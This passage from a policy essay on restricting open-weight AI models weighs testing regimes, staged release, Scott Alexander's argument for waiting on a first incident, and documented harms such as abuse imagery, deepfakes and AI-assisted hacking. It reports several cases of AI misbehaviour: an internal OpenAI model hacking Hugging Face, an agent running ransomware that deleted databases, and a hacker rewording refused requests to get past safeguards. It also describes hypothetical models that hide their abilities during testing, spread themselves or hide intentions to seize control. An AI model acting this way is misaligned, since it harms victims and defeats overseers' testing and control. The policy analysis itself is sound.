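Dario Amodei applies much of this reasoning in his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, which rejects a category-wide ban and calls open-weight models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. His greatest fear is that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful AI, and he thinks this danger is the same whether or not they publish the weights. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones in these respects. But he argues that barring American businesses from using them wouldn't reduce the risk, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

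He proposes compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Whether open models pose more risk, and whether developers can reduce it, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He rejects, especially for biology, the assumption in the industry letter that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, but he wants that question settled by testing too. He accepts that the testing would have to be global, which would require China's cooperation.

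This position is more moderate than his critics have suggested, but he doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails. If the developer must then add safeguards that work, an open developer may have no way to comply except by withholding the weights.

He also does not define "sufficiently capable". Regulators need a way to choose which models to test, and they usually go by the amount of computing used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

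Training compute is a poor stand-in for ability. Distillation gives a model abilities that would have taken far more compute to develop from scratch. Anthropic complains that Chinese developers do this. Better reasoning methods have had a similar effect, and a model can often do more if its user lets it work for longer. The number of weights is also only a rough guide. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times larger than others. These are good reasons not to restrict a model because of its training compute, but weaker reasons not to use compute to decide which models to test first, provided that regulators can also test a small model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

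### Releasing models in stages

Several proposals replace the choice between open and closed with a series of stages. Özcan and colleagues, who work at a Brussels think tank, want developers to open a model only as far as they can show it is safe. Most models could stay fully open, and developers would not have to withdraw existing ones. Above a threshold, only vetted researchers could download the weights, through an application process like those for medical databases. Others could work with the model in a controlled setting without obtaining the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements, and Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world would then go without them.

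Vetted downloads are the weakest part of the plan, because one dishonest or careless recipient can make the weights public. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later.

The framework by Tse and colleagues is notable because an open-weight developer helped to write it. Z.AI, as Zhipu is known abroad, produced it with the safety organisation Concordia AI. It sorts models into three zones:

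- **Green:** the developer may publish the weights, because the risk would stay acceptable even if somebody removed the safeguards or retrained the model for harm.
- **Yellow:** the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend the release.

Developers can't enforce identity checks or monitor use once a model's weights are public, so in practice a yellow model's weights have to stay private until better safeguards or stronger defences in society make it green. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

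Tse and colleagues also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Anterola and colleagues express a similar idea as a formula. They estimate yearly harm by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds, the damage from each success and an exposure factor. This factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through its developer's service, lower if only vetted people have access, and can be higher for open weights. On their figures, the developer of a model like Mythos Preview would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% to keep the added damage below $1 billion a year. Many of those figures are the researchers' own guesses, so the formula is more useful for deciding what to measure than for setting a limit.

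Ability and exposure may still not be enough to decide whether to restrict a model. Commey calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule", because two equally capable models may deserve different treatment if attackers can already get a substitute for one of them.

The American developer Thinking Machines has also accepted staged release. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes testing its open-weight model Inkling with the refusals trained away and finding no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company intends to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each stage, but admits it hasn't yet settled what evidence should allow a model to move to the next one. Tse and colleagues leave their thresholds to "holistic judgment". Staged release gives developers time to learn more about a model, but someone still has to decide when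 it is safe enough to publish.

### Who gains from a strict threshold

Closed developers have a financial interest in strict thresholds. Commey notes that a closed developer keeps its subscription income and users' data whether or not withholding weights makes anyone safer, so it may want more restriction than is good for society. Open developers can have the opposite bias, because releasing weights can attract users and undercut a competitor's product, while the harm from any misuse falls on other people.

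Amodei answers the charge of self-interest by saying that he opposes bans that would protect American AI companies from competition. This answers the charge well for bans but less completely for thresholds. Even a threshold that treated all models alike would favour closed developers, because they could respond to a dangerous rating by adding monitoring and go on selling access. That advantage gives them a reason to want the threshold set low, though it doesn't show bad faith.

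Some open-weight developers support thresholds, which suggests that thresholds are more than a commercial tactic. Not all of these developers are disinterested, however. Thinking Machines sells a service for fine-tuning models on its own servers, and its plan includes such a service as a stage before open release.

Every developer has a stake in where the threshold is set, so a public body would be better placed to set it. California, home to several of the leading developers, has not given a public body that role. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit the state's new AI safety law, but those practices are still based on the company's own framework. Anterola and colleagues point out that the law penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, not for falling short of a shared standard. A company there can therefore still choose the threshold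 by which the state will judge it.

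## The case for waiting until a first serious incident

The blogger Scott Alexander, who belongs to the loose movement that worries about superintelligent AI, expects serious harm from stronger open-weight models but opposes restricting them now. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), an essay prompted by the industry letter, he doubts that open-weight models can last, because anyone can retrain them to commit crimes. But he expects a small disaster to come before any large one, and governments to react to it with a ban. Until then, he thinks people who worry about AI should save their political effort for dangers that will give no warning.

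He also thinks open-weight models are worth protecting because they are the only kind a user can truly own, which could matter a great deal if the economy comes to depend on AI.

### Small disasters before large ones

Alexander believes that people resent paying for protection against a disaster that hasn't happened, and that once it begins they resent anyone who urges restraint. His examples are the September 11 attacks, COVID, and the recent hacking of Hugging Face by an internal OpenAI model. Because campaigning early is hard and thankless, he would do it only where waiting for the "first foreshock" would be too late.

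He thinks restrictions to prevent hacking can wait. Criminals already hack hundreds of people a day, and with better open-weight models they would hack more. After billions of dollars in damage and a round of lawsuits, the government would ban open weights. Or defenders might protect themselves with their own AI, which would make a ban unnecessary. He finds it implausible that the government would do nothing while the internet collapsed.

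Bioterrorism frightens Alexander more, but he notes that most bioterrorists are bad at it. In Wikipedia's list of attacks by people not working for a state, the median number of deaths is zero, and classic agents such as anthrax and ricin don't scale to mass killing. He also argues that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An anthrax mailing that would have killed one person would then kill two, and he expects the government to respond by panicking and banning everything.

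If AI's help grows continuously, the order of events is hard to dispute, since anything that grows from one to a thousand passes two on the way. But the doubling may not be visible. Alexander's example is an attack that already kills someone. In the previous section's ten-step attack, raising each step's chance of success from 50% to 54% doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but only from about one in a thousand to two in a thousand, and nobody would notice. Making a contagious pathogen from scratch is more like that ten-step attack than like mailing anthrax.

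The median death toll is also a poor guide when one pandemic could kill more people than all other attacks combined. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with bioweapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. Most of those deaths come from a small added chance, somewhat above 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID, which killed around 30 million people. A chance of exactly 0.1% would average only 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would take a chance nearer 0.3% or a deadlier disease. Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain. If it is roughly right, most years would still pass without a major attack.

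### Why AI takeover is different

Alexander exempts one danger from his advice to wait: a superintelligent AI might seize control from humans. He argues that such an AI would act like an intelligent enemy and hide its intentions, as Japan did before Pearl Harbor, until it could win with a single strike. Preparing for it might also take years of research, so starting after the strike would be too late. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, makes a similar case. Any AI clumsy enough to cause a survivable disaster would be much weaker than a superintelligence, and companies could respond that the remedy was a smarter AI.

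Bioterrorism differs from takeover in that many human attackers act separately, and some of them will bungle it. Secrecy alone doesn't separate the two, because competent terrorists also hide their preparations. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the danger depends on whom the tools help most. If the tools mainly help unskilled loners, a run of failed or minor attacks should come first. But if they mainly help a few trained biologists, the first known attack could be a large one, and Alexander's reason for not waiting on takeover would also apply to bioterrorism.

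Despite the exemption, Alexander doesn't favour restricting open weights to protect against takeover. He estimates that closed models are about six months ahead, so their developers would have time to prepare for a dangerous open model if they had learned to align their own. He adds that people who download a model can use it but can't build a better one, because that takes too much computing power. danielms reasons similarly and points to a bill in Congress that would ban artificial superintelligence. A commenter on Greenblatt's post raised a harder case, in which a model hides its abilities during testing, the developer publishes it, and it then spreads by itself. A six-month lead is much less useful if tests on closed models also miss the danger.

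### The chance of no warning

The objection Alexander takes most seriously is about timing. Few people ever attempt bioterrorism and AI is improving quickly, so the interval between twofold and thousandfold help could pass without a single attack to serve as a warning.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the length of that interval. Suppose people attempt attacks independently of one another, at an average rate of *r* a year, and the window between minor and extreme uplift lasts *w* years. The expected number of attempts in the window is *rw*, and the chance that there are none is exp(−*rw*). The inputs below are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones:

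| Attempts a year | Window of 6 months | Window of 1 year | Window of 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 61% | 22% |
| 2 | 37% | 14% | 0.2% |

Going from twofold to a thousandfold takes about nine doublings, so even over the one-year window, uplift would have to double about every six weeks. Progress on a particular task can be that abrupt. Closed models went from never finishing the simulated 32-step network attack in February 2026 to sometimes finishing it in April. Progress in biology should be slower because it involves physical work. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, counts laboratories, trained staff and DNA suppliers among the remaining barriers, though it thinks these are weakening.

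Alexander replies that uplift would also raise the number of attempts. If the rate rose steadily from 0.5 to 3.5 a year over a one-year window, the expected number of attempts would be 2, and the chance of no warning would fall from 61% to 14%. Attempts could plausibly increase because some people who would otherwise lack the skill may now try. Greenblatt describes a more worrying possibility, in which heavily publicised early incidents inspire imitators, as mass shootings have in the United States. The first incident would then help cause later ones, and the imitators could use the same weights.

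However, an attempt serves as a warning only if people notice it and connect it with AI. If only one attempt in four meets that condition, two attempts a year produce an average of one warning every two years, and the 14% rises back to 61%. The warning also has to leave time to act. If a government needs six months, only attempts in the first half of a one-year window count, which by itself raises the 14% to 37%.

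Alexander's argument is very strong for hacking, because with a thousand relevant attacks a year, even a one-week window would almost certainly contain several. He expects the hacking alone to get people's attention, whatever happens in biology. If the response were a general ban on open weights, it would also protect against bioterrorism, but a compulsory test for hacking ability would do little to stop a model that was dangerous only in biology.

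### Whether governments would respond

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Alexander's essay, but others have criticised the idea of waiting. In *AI #181* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz attacks a public letter by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. As Mowshowitz reads it, Zuckerberg would monitor physical materials and leave laboratories to take their own precautions, but do little else about biological risk until people start getting hurt. Mowshowitz objects that this ignores a risk because nobody can quantify it. The criticism doesn't quite fit Alexander, who takes the risk seriously and gives a reason to expect a warning.

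*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), a LessWrong post that favours halting frontier AI development, lists conditions that an incident must meet before it leads to effective action. Among other things, the incident has to come early enough, people have to blame AI for it, and they have to respond by turning against AI development. A pandemic might meet none of these conditions. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID, and a pathogen designed with AI might carry no trace of AI's involvement. If the attacker had used a closed model, investigators might find evidence in the developer's records, but someone running an open-weight model at home leaves no such records. Governments might also respond to a pandemic by funding more AI for medicine.

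Investigators can more easily trace a cyberattack to AI, but people may get used to a gradual increase in attacks. The post compares two attacks that predate capable AI agents. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security field. In 2021, an attack on the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, led to shortages and panic buying, and the White House became involved. The federal government then imposed security rules on pipeline operators. A similar response to AI-assisted hacking would improve the targets' security without restricting open weights.

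If Anyone Builds It uses two of Alexander's own examples against waiting. COVID didn't end the research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though a laboratory leak may have caused the pandemic. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them but which some officials had already wanted to remove. Iraq fits Alexander's claim that governments react strongly, but it also suggests that they may carry out whatever plan is ready. The anthrax letters of 2001 are a better precedent for him. They killed five people, and Congress tightened the rules on handling dangerous pathogens within a year, long before investigators concluded that an American government scientist had sent the letters.

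The response to the Hugging Face hack, which Mowshowitz calls "our clearest fire alarm yet", has been weaker than Alexander's theory predicts. OpenAI tightened security around Astra, a newer model, but Mowshowitz couldn't tell whether the hack was the reason. The White House's August framework was voluntary and excluded open models. Defenders of open weights even gained an argument from the hack, because Hugging Face said it had needed open models to respond, and Zuckerberg repeated the point in his letter.

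Officials have taken more forceful action even without a disaster. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* (2026) describes how the US government used export-control powers to restrict access to two Anthropic models after concerns about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. But those models were closed, so Anthropic could still cut off access.

### Copies that outlast a ban

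Even a strong reaction to a first incident would come after people had copied the weights of the model that caused it. A new law could prevent the release of later models, but it couldn't recall that one. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

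Alexander's essay doesn't address this objection. His best answer would be that a copied model stays roughly as dangerous as it was. If the model behind the first incident makes attackers twice as effective, waiting leaves the world with those attackers, but a ban after the incident still prevents the release of a model that would make them a thousand times as effective. Fast progress might seem to help, because the copied model would soon be out of date.

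But the model used in the first incident may not be the strongest one available when the ban takes effect. An attacker may need months to prepare and a legislature months to act, and developers will keep releasing models in the meantime. Suppose a model doubles an attacker's effectiveness, the first attack comes six months after its release, and the ban follows six months after the attack. If uplift doubles every two months, it will have doubled six more times by then, and the strongest model left in circulation will multiply an attacker's effectiveness by 128. If uplift doubles only once a year, the figure will be 4. These inputs are illustrative too, but they show that the objection is stronger when progress is fast.

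Waiting for a first serious incident is riskiest in biology, where a timely warning is also least certain. An old model should become less useful to criminals as companies fix the software flaws it can find, perhaps with help from newer models. Sound advice about making a pathogen would stay useful for longer. Greenblatt thinks that much stricter screening of DNA orders could remove most of the danger from models that only help amateurs, but not from models that help with advanced weapons research.

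### Campaigners and governments

Alexander advises campaigners against a fight over open weights because he expects it to use up all their influence and still fail. The White House's retreat from a ban after the industry's outcry suggests he is right about their chances. That is a good reason for a small movement to choose other causes, but it gives a legislature that already has the votes no reason to hold back. The argument is also weaker against compulsory testing, which some defenders of open weights accept. Alexander would still support otherwise good policies that happened to harm open weights, provided their supporters admitted the harm.

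Greenblatt had given campaigners similar advice a year earlier for a different reason. He thought open-weight models helped outside researchers study AI safety and made the public more aware of what AI could do, and that this probably reduced the risk of AI takeover by enough to outweigh the deaths from bioweapons. A commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest models, and Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain. He expected open release to become harmful once models could significantly speed up AI research or survive and spread without human help. This amounts to a high capability threshold that doesn't depend on an incident happening first.

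Governments can also prepare while they wait. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* suggests that if open models catch up with closed ones, developers should have to give defenders time to use a new model before publishing its weights. Lawfare urges the administration to hire technical staff and standardise its evaluations of open models, because a sudden jump in ability could otherwise force it to choose between a crackdown and acceptance. This preparation would also shorten the delay between a first incident and a new law. In the example above, where uplift doubles every two months, acting two months sooner would halve the uplift from the strongest model left in circulation.

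## What harm open-weight models have done so far

People have used open-weight models to do serious harm, above all by making sexual images of children and of women who did not consent. The evidence for other kinds of harm is weaker. Investigators have caught hackers using open-weight models and suspect that fraudsters use them too, but they often can't tell which model a criminal used or whether it ran on a private computer. Nobody appears to have publicly attributed a mass killing or an infrastructure collapse to an open-weight model.

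Most of the harm that anyone has firmly linked to open weights comes from image generators, although the political dispute is mostly about language models. People have been able to download Stability AI's Stable Diffusion since 2022 and Black Forest Labs' Flux since 2024. Both turn a written description into a picture and can run on a home computer.

### Sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that traces sexual images of children online and works to remove them, assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, and 65% of them fell into the most severe category in British law, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI. In the first half of 2026, the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-made images, 40% more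 than in all of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

AI-made material is still a small part of what the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) deals with. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* records 491 reports containing realistic AI imagery in 2025, up from 193 the year before. The charity confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse images of all kinds that year, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), so about one report in 640 involved AI. The totals also depend on where the analysts look and what the public sends them, so the jump from 13 videos to 3,443 doesn't mean that offenders made 265 times as many.

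Some of the evidence that open-weight models are behind much of this material comes from offenders. The IWF calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for people making such images, because they run offline, accept any request and have no effective moderation. Its analysts have watched offenders on hidden forums warn each other against online services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and some forums ban members who use them. Offenders say they fear that a company could keep records and identify them. This evidence is unusually direct because it connects the harm to the lack of monitoring that distinguishes open-weight models from closed ones.

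Offenders also adapt the models. In December 2025, analysts found 202 adapted models on one forum, and some reproduced the likenesses of known abuse victims. The IWF describes a woman in her twenties whom it calls Olivia. Someone she trusted abused her between the ages of three and eight, and the images her abuser took have spread widely online. Offenders have trained freely downloadable models on those images to make new images of her.

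Nobody knows how many of the 8,029 items came from open-weight models. The IWF's totals include AI images from any source, and analysts have also found illegal images on chatbot sites, whose operators may use open-weight or closed models. Investigators can rarely tell from an image which software made it, because offenders can delete the hidden data that identifies the software. The rise in videos coincided with the release of several open-weight video models in 2025, but the IWF says only that these "may also have contributed". Judging by what offenders tell each other, open-weight models probably made most of the material.

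Some people argue that artificial images do less harm because they don't require the abuse of a child, or could even serve as a substitute. The IWF has found no evidence that they work as a substitute. It cites a 2021 survey by the Finnish group Protect Children, in which 37% of users of child abuse material said they had sought direct contact with a child after viewing it. The survey predates realistic AI images and doesn't show that viewing the material led them to seek contact, so it is weak evidence about how AI images affect viewers. The harm to someone like Olivia doesn't depend on how the images affect viewers.

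Children are reporting more suspected fake sexual images of themselves. Report Remove, a British service for under-18s who want sexual images of themselves taken offline, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 involving images the children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, some of the images may come from ordinary editing software, so the figures don't show how much of the problem is due to AI, let alone to open-weight models.

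### Deepfakes of adults

People have adapted open-weight image models to make deepfakes, which are realistic artificial images of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models on the two main sites for sharing image models, each adapted to depict a particular person. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Nearly all the models were on one site, Civitai. In a closer study of about 2,000 of them, 96% depicted women, and the researchers found no sign that any of the women had agreed. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

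The descriptions of many of these models indicated that they were for sexual images, which the hosting sites forbid. Others may be for jokes or fan art. The researchers made no images themselves, for ethical reasons, and didn't count the images that other people had made. One download might lead to thousands of images or to none. They counted only public models, not those that people trade privately.

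The IWF counts actual images but usually can't tell which model made them. Hawkins and colleagues counted derivatives of open-weight models, mostly Stable Diffusion or Flux, so they know which models are involved but not how many people these have hurt. Together, the two sets of figures make it hard to doubt that open image models have harmed a large number of people, though the number is unknown.

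Anyone with a good home computer can adapt an open-weight image model in minutes to make fake nude pictures. People made such pictures with Photoshop long before these models existed, and some would do so again if the models disappeared, but editing a photograph convincingly takes skill. Closed image generators usually have filters that make them harder to produce, but a person who runs an open-weight model privately can switch its filters off.

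For image models, this undermines the argument from home use, because much of the harm comes from the private use on ordinary machines that defenders find reassuring. They can still make the argument if they make it only about language models.

### Fraud and phishing

Fraud is probably the most common criminal use of language models, but also the hardest to trace to a particular model. Phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, require only fluent text, which small open-weight models have been able to write for years. A finished message doesn't show which model wrote it, and victims and the police may not even know that AI was involved.

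Published evidence about open-weight models mostly concerns what criminals could do. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, an analyst of ransomware gangs says attackers can download Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and use it to write phishing emails and fraud scripts. Previously, they had to buy criminal chatbots or stolen access to closed models. Another researcher had seen members of Russian-language forums discuss how easily they could get around the model's refusals. Neither describes an actual fraud, and the second adds that much of the AI-made malicious software seen so far isn't very good and that most criminals lack the skill to use AI on a much larger scale.

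In 2023 somebody advertised WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals reportedly built on the open-weight model GPT-J. Its sale shows that there was demand for it, but not how much money anyone stole with it.

Most documented cases involve closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists scams as one of seven areas in which the company caught people misusing Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. One case involved a network of fake dating apps, and another an online shop for stolen payment cards. Cisco's security research group, Talos, recovered the records of a spammer who used AI to build a system for emailing tens of millions of addresses, but its account doesn't name the model.

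Criminals have very likely used open-weight models for fraud, since the models are cheap and well suited to it. But nobody on either side of the dispute has offered a reliable figure for the losses.

### Intrusions into computer networks

Four investigations from the summer of 2026 describe how hackers used AI. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a hacker based in Zhuhai, China. The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 studied groups linked to the Chinese state, and NDTV reported its findings in *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack that the security company Sysdig observed. OALABS Research obtained the files of a hacker who appears to live in Addis Ababa, and *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) summarises the case.

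| Attacker | Model | How the attacker reached it | Confirmed damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker in Zhuhai | DeepSeek | The developer's own online service | None from the AI's own attacks; data theft from three organisations and control of 11 systems through manual work |
| Chinese state-linked groups | Often DeepSeek or another open-weight model, sometimes Claude | Not stated for the open-weight models | A break-in at a Taiwanese technology company, involving Claude |
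| "Jadepuffer" | Unknown | Unknown | Destruction of a company's live databases |
| Hacker in Addis Ababa | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed | The developers' services, partly through stolen installations of Claude's software | Break-ins at 14 or more companies |

Supporters of restriction fear that criminals blocked by closed models will switch to open-weight ones, and the Zhuhai case comes closest to confirming this. The hacker had set up coding tools from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Chinese ones. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believes the hacker used. Unit 42 infers that such controls "likely" led the hacker to choose DeepSeek as the most permissive option. This is reasonable, but the recovered files don't show why the hacker chose DeepSeek, and price or convenience may also have mattered.

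In a session in May, DeepSeek looked for vulnerable systems, concluded that its first approach would not work, researched a more promising one and tried again. Unit 42 found no evidence that it received further instructions along the way. Login requirements on the targets stopped every attempt, but Unit 42 thinks the attempts failed narrowly and would have succeeded against less carefully configured systems. The hacker did all the confirmed damage by hand, with conventional methods, and persistently targeted a government body in Malaysia.

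The hacker also used DeepSeek only through the company's own service, so DeepSeek could have monitored the requests and closed the account, as OpenAI did. The attack could have happened the same way if DeepSeek had kept its weights secret but run the service with the same lax controls. The case is therefore better evidence about weak safeguards at one developer than about downloadable weights. Open weights would have mattered if DeepSeek had closed the account, because the hacker could have switched to another company that hosts the model or, with enough hardware, run it privately.

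TeamT5's findings suggest wider use. According to NDTV, the firm found that state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI. TeamT5 has obtained scripts and logs that show attackers using DeepSeek at several stages of an attack, and it names three groups that used DeepSeek or a model that was probably DeepSeek. Its chief analyst attributes the model's popularity to "very low cyber guardrails" and fairly high ability.

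Attacks doubled after the groups adopted AI, but this doesn't establish that open-weight models caused the increase. The groups may also have hired more people or received new orders, and TeamT5 couldn't always identify the model they used. The article doesn't make clear whether any attacks using DeepSeek succeeded. The two successful break-ins it describes in any detail involved closed models. One group used Claude to move around inside the Taiwanese technology company's network, and a maker of hacking software used ChatGPT in an attack on a Western think tank. The researchers had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, which they believe costs too much for hackers to run.

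Jadepuffer did more lasting damage. An AI agent broke into a server, moved on to a company's live database and encrypted 1,342 configuration records. It never saved the key, so the company couldn't have recovered the records even by paying the ransom. The agent then deleted whole databases. Clark considers this the first documented ransomware attack that a language model ran from beginning to end, partly because the agent regularly explained its own actions in its code. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) is more sceptical, pointing out that a seemingly unskilled person still directed the agent.

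However automated the attack was, it isn't evidence for or against open-weight models, because Sysdig couldn't see the attacker's own setup and never identified the model. The agent searched the first server for stolen access keys to OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Jadepuffer returned in July with a program designed to destroy trained AI models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*. The program targeted, among others, the file formats people usually use to share open weights, so users of open-weight models may also be victims of such attacks.

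The hacker in Addis Ababa broke into the most companies of the four, using closed models. OALABS found that he gave Claude vague instructions and let it work out the rest. The models' safeguards did little to stop him. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Claude flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) adds that he routinely hijacked other people's installations of Claude's software, and notes that there is no confirmation in the logs that he made money from any of this.

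Uren thinks the same hacker could now "easily" do as much with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally. That is plausible, since the closed models the hacker used are no longer at the frontier, but it is Uren's opinion and nobody has tested it on this case. If Uren is right, a similar hacker could work without an account that a provider could close.

The most damaging AI-assisted intrusions on record, where investigators know the model, used closed models. Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations in September 2025 and got into a few of them. The company's latest report describes criminals who broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Even the intrusion at Hugging Face involved a closed OpenAI model.

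### Why the record is incomplete

Defenders of open weights could cite this in their favour, and part of the explanation does support them. Closed models were generally more capable during this period, and TeamT5's chief analyst describes Western models as "highly sought-after". But misuse of closed models also leaves more evidence.

A closed developer keeps records of what its customers ask for. Anthropic could follow criminals through several stages of an operation because they used its service, and it publishes its findings every few months. It doesn't claim its cases are typical, since it chooses the most notable ones. The Google Threat Intelligence Group also draws on information from Google's Gemini models. No developer of open-weight models publishes a comparable report, and nobody could compile one for copies that people run at home.

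Companies may hold some of the missing record. Hackers often use open-weight models through a company's servers, since the largest models need expensive machines. DeepSeek presumably has records of the requests from Zhuhai, but it didn't respond to a request for comment for the news story on TeamT5's findings. If hosting companies and developers published what they know, outsiders could learn much about the misuse of open-weight models, though nothing about models run on private computers.

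Investigators without access to a provider's records depend on what attackers leave behind, which also makes the use of closed models easier to discover. Cisco Talos built its collection from prompt histories that tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini leave on a user's machine. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported from this collection that hackers were using "mostly closed AI models", but such a collection would contain mostly closed models even if hackers used both kinds equally. Talos saw one hacker abandon a restricted model for an "uncensored" version that completed the task. People usually make such versions by altering open weights, although Talos doesn't identify this one.

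Suppose hackers carry out 1,000 AI-assisted attacks, half with closed models and half with open-weight models on their own machines. If investigators can identify the model in 20% of the closed cases and 2% of the open ones, they will know of 100 attacks with closed models and only 10 with open ones. These percentages are invented, and the real ones are unknown. We therefore can't infer from the published cases which kind of model hackers use more, but the example gives no reason to believe that the hidden misuse of open weights is large.

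Detection also depends partly on luck. Unit 42 learned about the Zhuhai hacker because the AI agent accidentally made its owner's files public. OALABS identified the hacker it investigated after he asked Claude to edit his CV on a machine he was using for attacks. A more careful criminal with a local model might never appear in a report.

Incident records can also overstate harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a public database of AI incidents. Its entry on the Zhuhai case, *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), states that the AI "directly and indirectly led to harm", but also that the autonomous attacks failed and conventional ones did the damage. The entry presents as fact that the hacker chose DeepSeek because other developers' controls had blocked similar misuse, which Unit 42 considered only likely. An AI wrote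 the entry's explanation. Anyone counting entries would record this case as harm by an open-weight model, though the model's own attacks compromised nobody.

Errors in counting sexual images are mostly undercounts. Offenders store models and pictures on their own devices and exchange them through encrypted channels, where the Internet Watch Foundation can't see them. Its analysts believe that far more models have been adapted for abuse than they can find.

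### What "little harm" can mean

Catastrophes are harder to miss than fraud or private abuse. If an attack had killed thousands of people or shut down a country's electricity, the public would know about it even if nobody knew which model had helped. None of the investigations described here involved mass deaths or the failure of essential services. Scott Alexander expects open-weight models to cause a disaster eventually, but in August 2026 he still wrote of the first small one as a future event. An open-weight model could have contributed to a known attack without anyone discovering it, but there is no public evidence of a catastrophe that one might have helped cause.

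Open-weight models have caused no known catastrophe, but they have done substantial harm of some kinds. Premise 2 of the case against restriction, that no major harm has followed, is therefore true only if "major" means catastrophic. People have used open image models to create sexual images of real children and to produce tens of thousands of tools for depicting particular women. Nobody can reliably remove every copy of those images, so some victims will live with them permanently. The confirmed harm from open-weight language models alone is much smaller, and the uncertainty about it is greater.

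Some open-weight models already meet the demonstrated-harm standard. Britain has made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed to generate child abuse images. A person could consistently support that law and oppose any limit on Kimi K3, because the law covers models built for abuse, not general-purpose ones.

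## What a record without catastrophe can prove

The lack of any known catastrophe from open-weight language models is some evidence that they are safe, and statisticians have standard methods for working out how much. The evidence is fairly weak even for current models, because people haven't used them for very long. For more capable models, the strength of the evidence also depends on how closely they resemble the earlier ones.

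### The rule of three

Suppose catastrophes happen independently of one another, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of having none in *T* years is exp(−λ*T*), so a clean record becomes less likely as the rate rises. Statisticians conventionally rule out any rate that would give a clean record less than a 5% chance. The highest remaining rate satisfies exp(−λ*T*) = 0.05, which gives λ*T* ≈ 3, so the upper bound on the rate is about 3/*T*.

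Doctors use the same rule, counting patients instead of years. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has treated 100 patients without a particular injury can rule out a risk above 3%, but not a risk of 2%.

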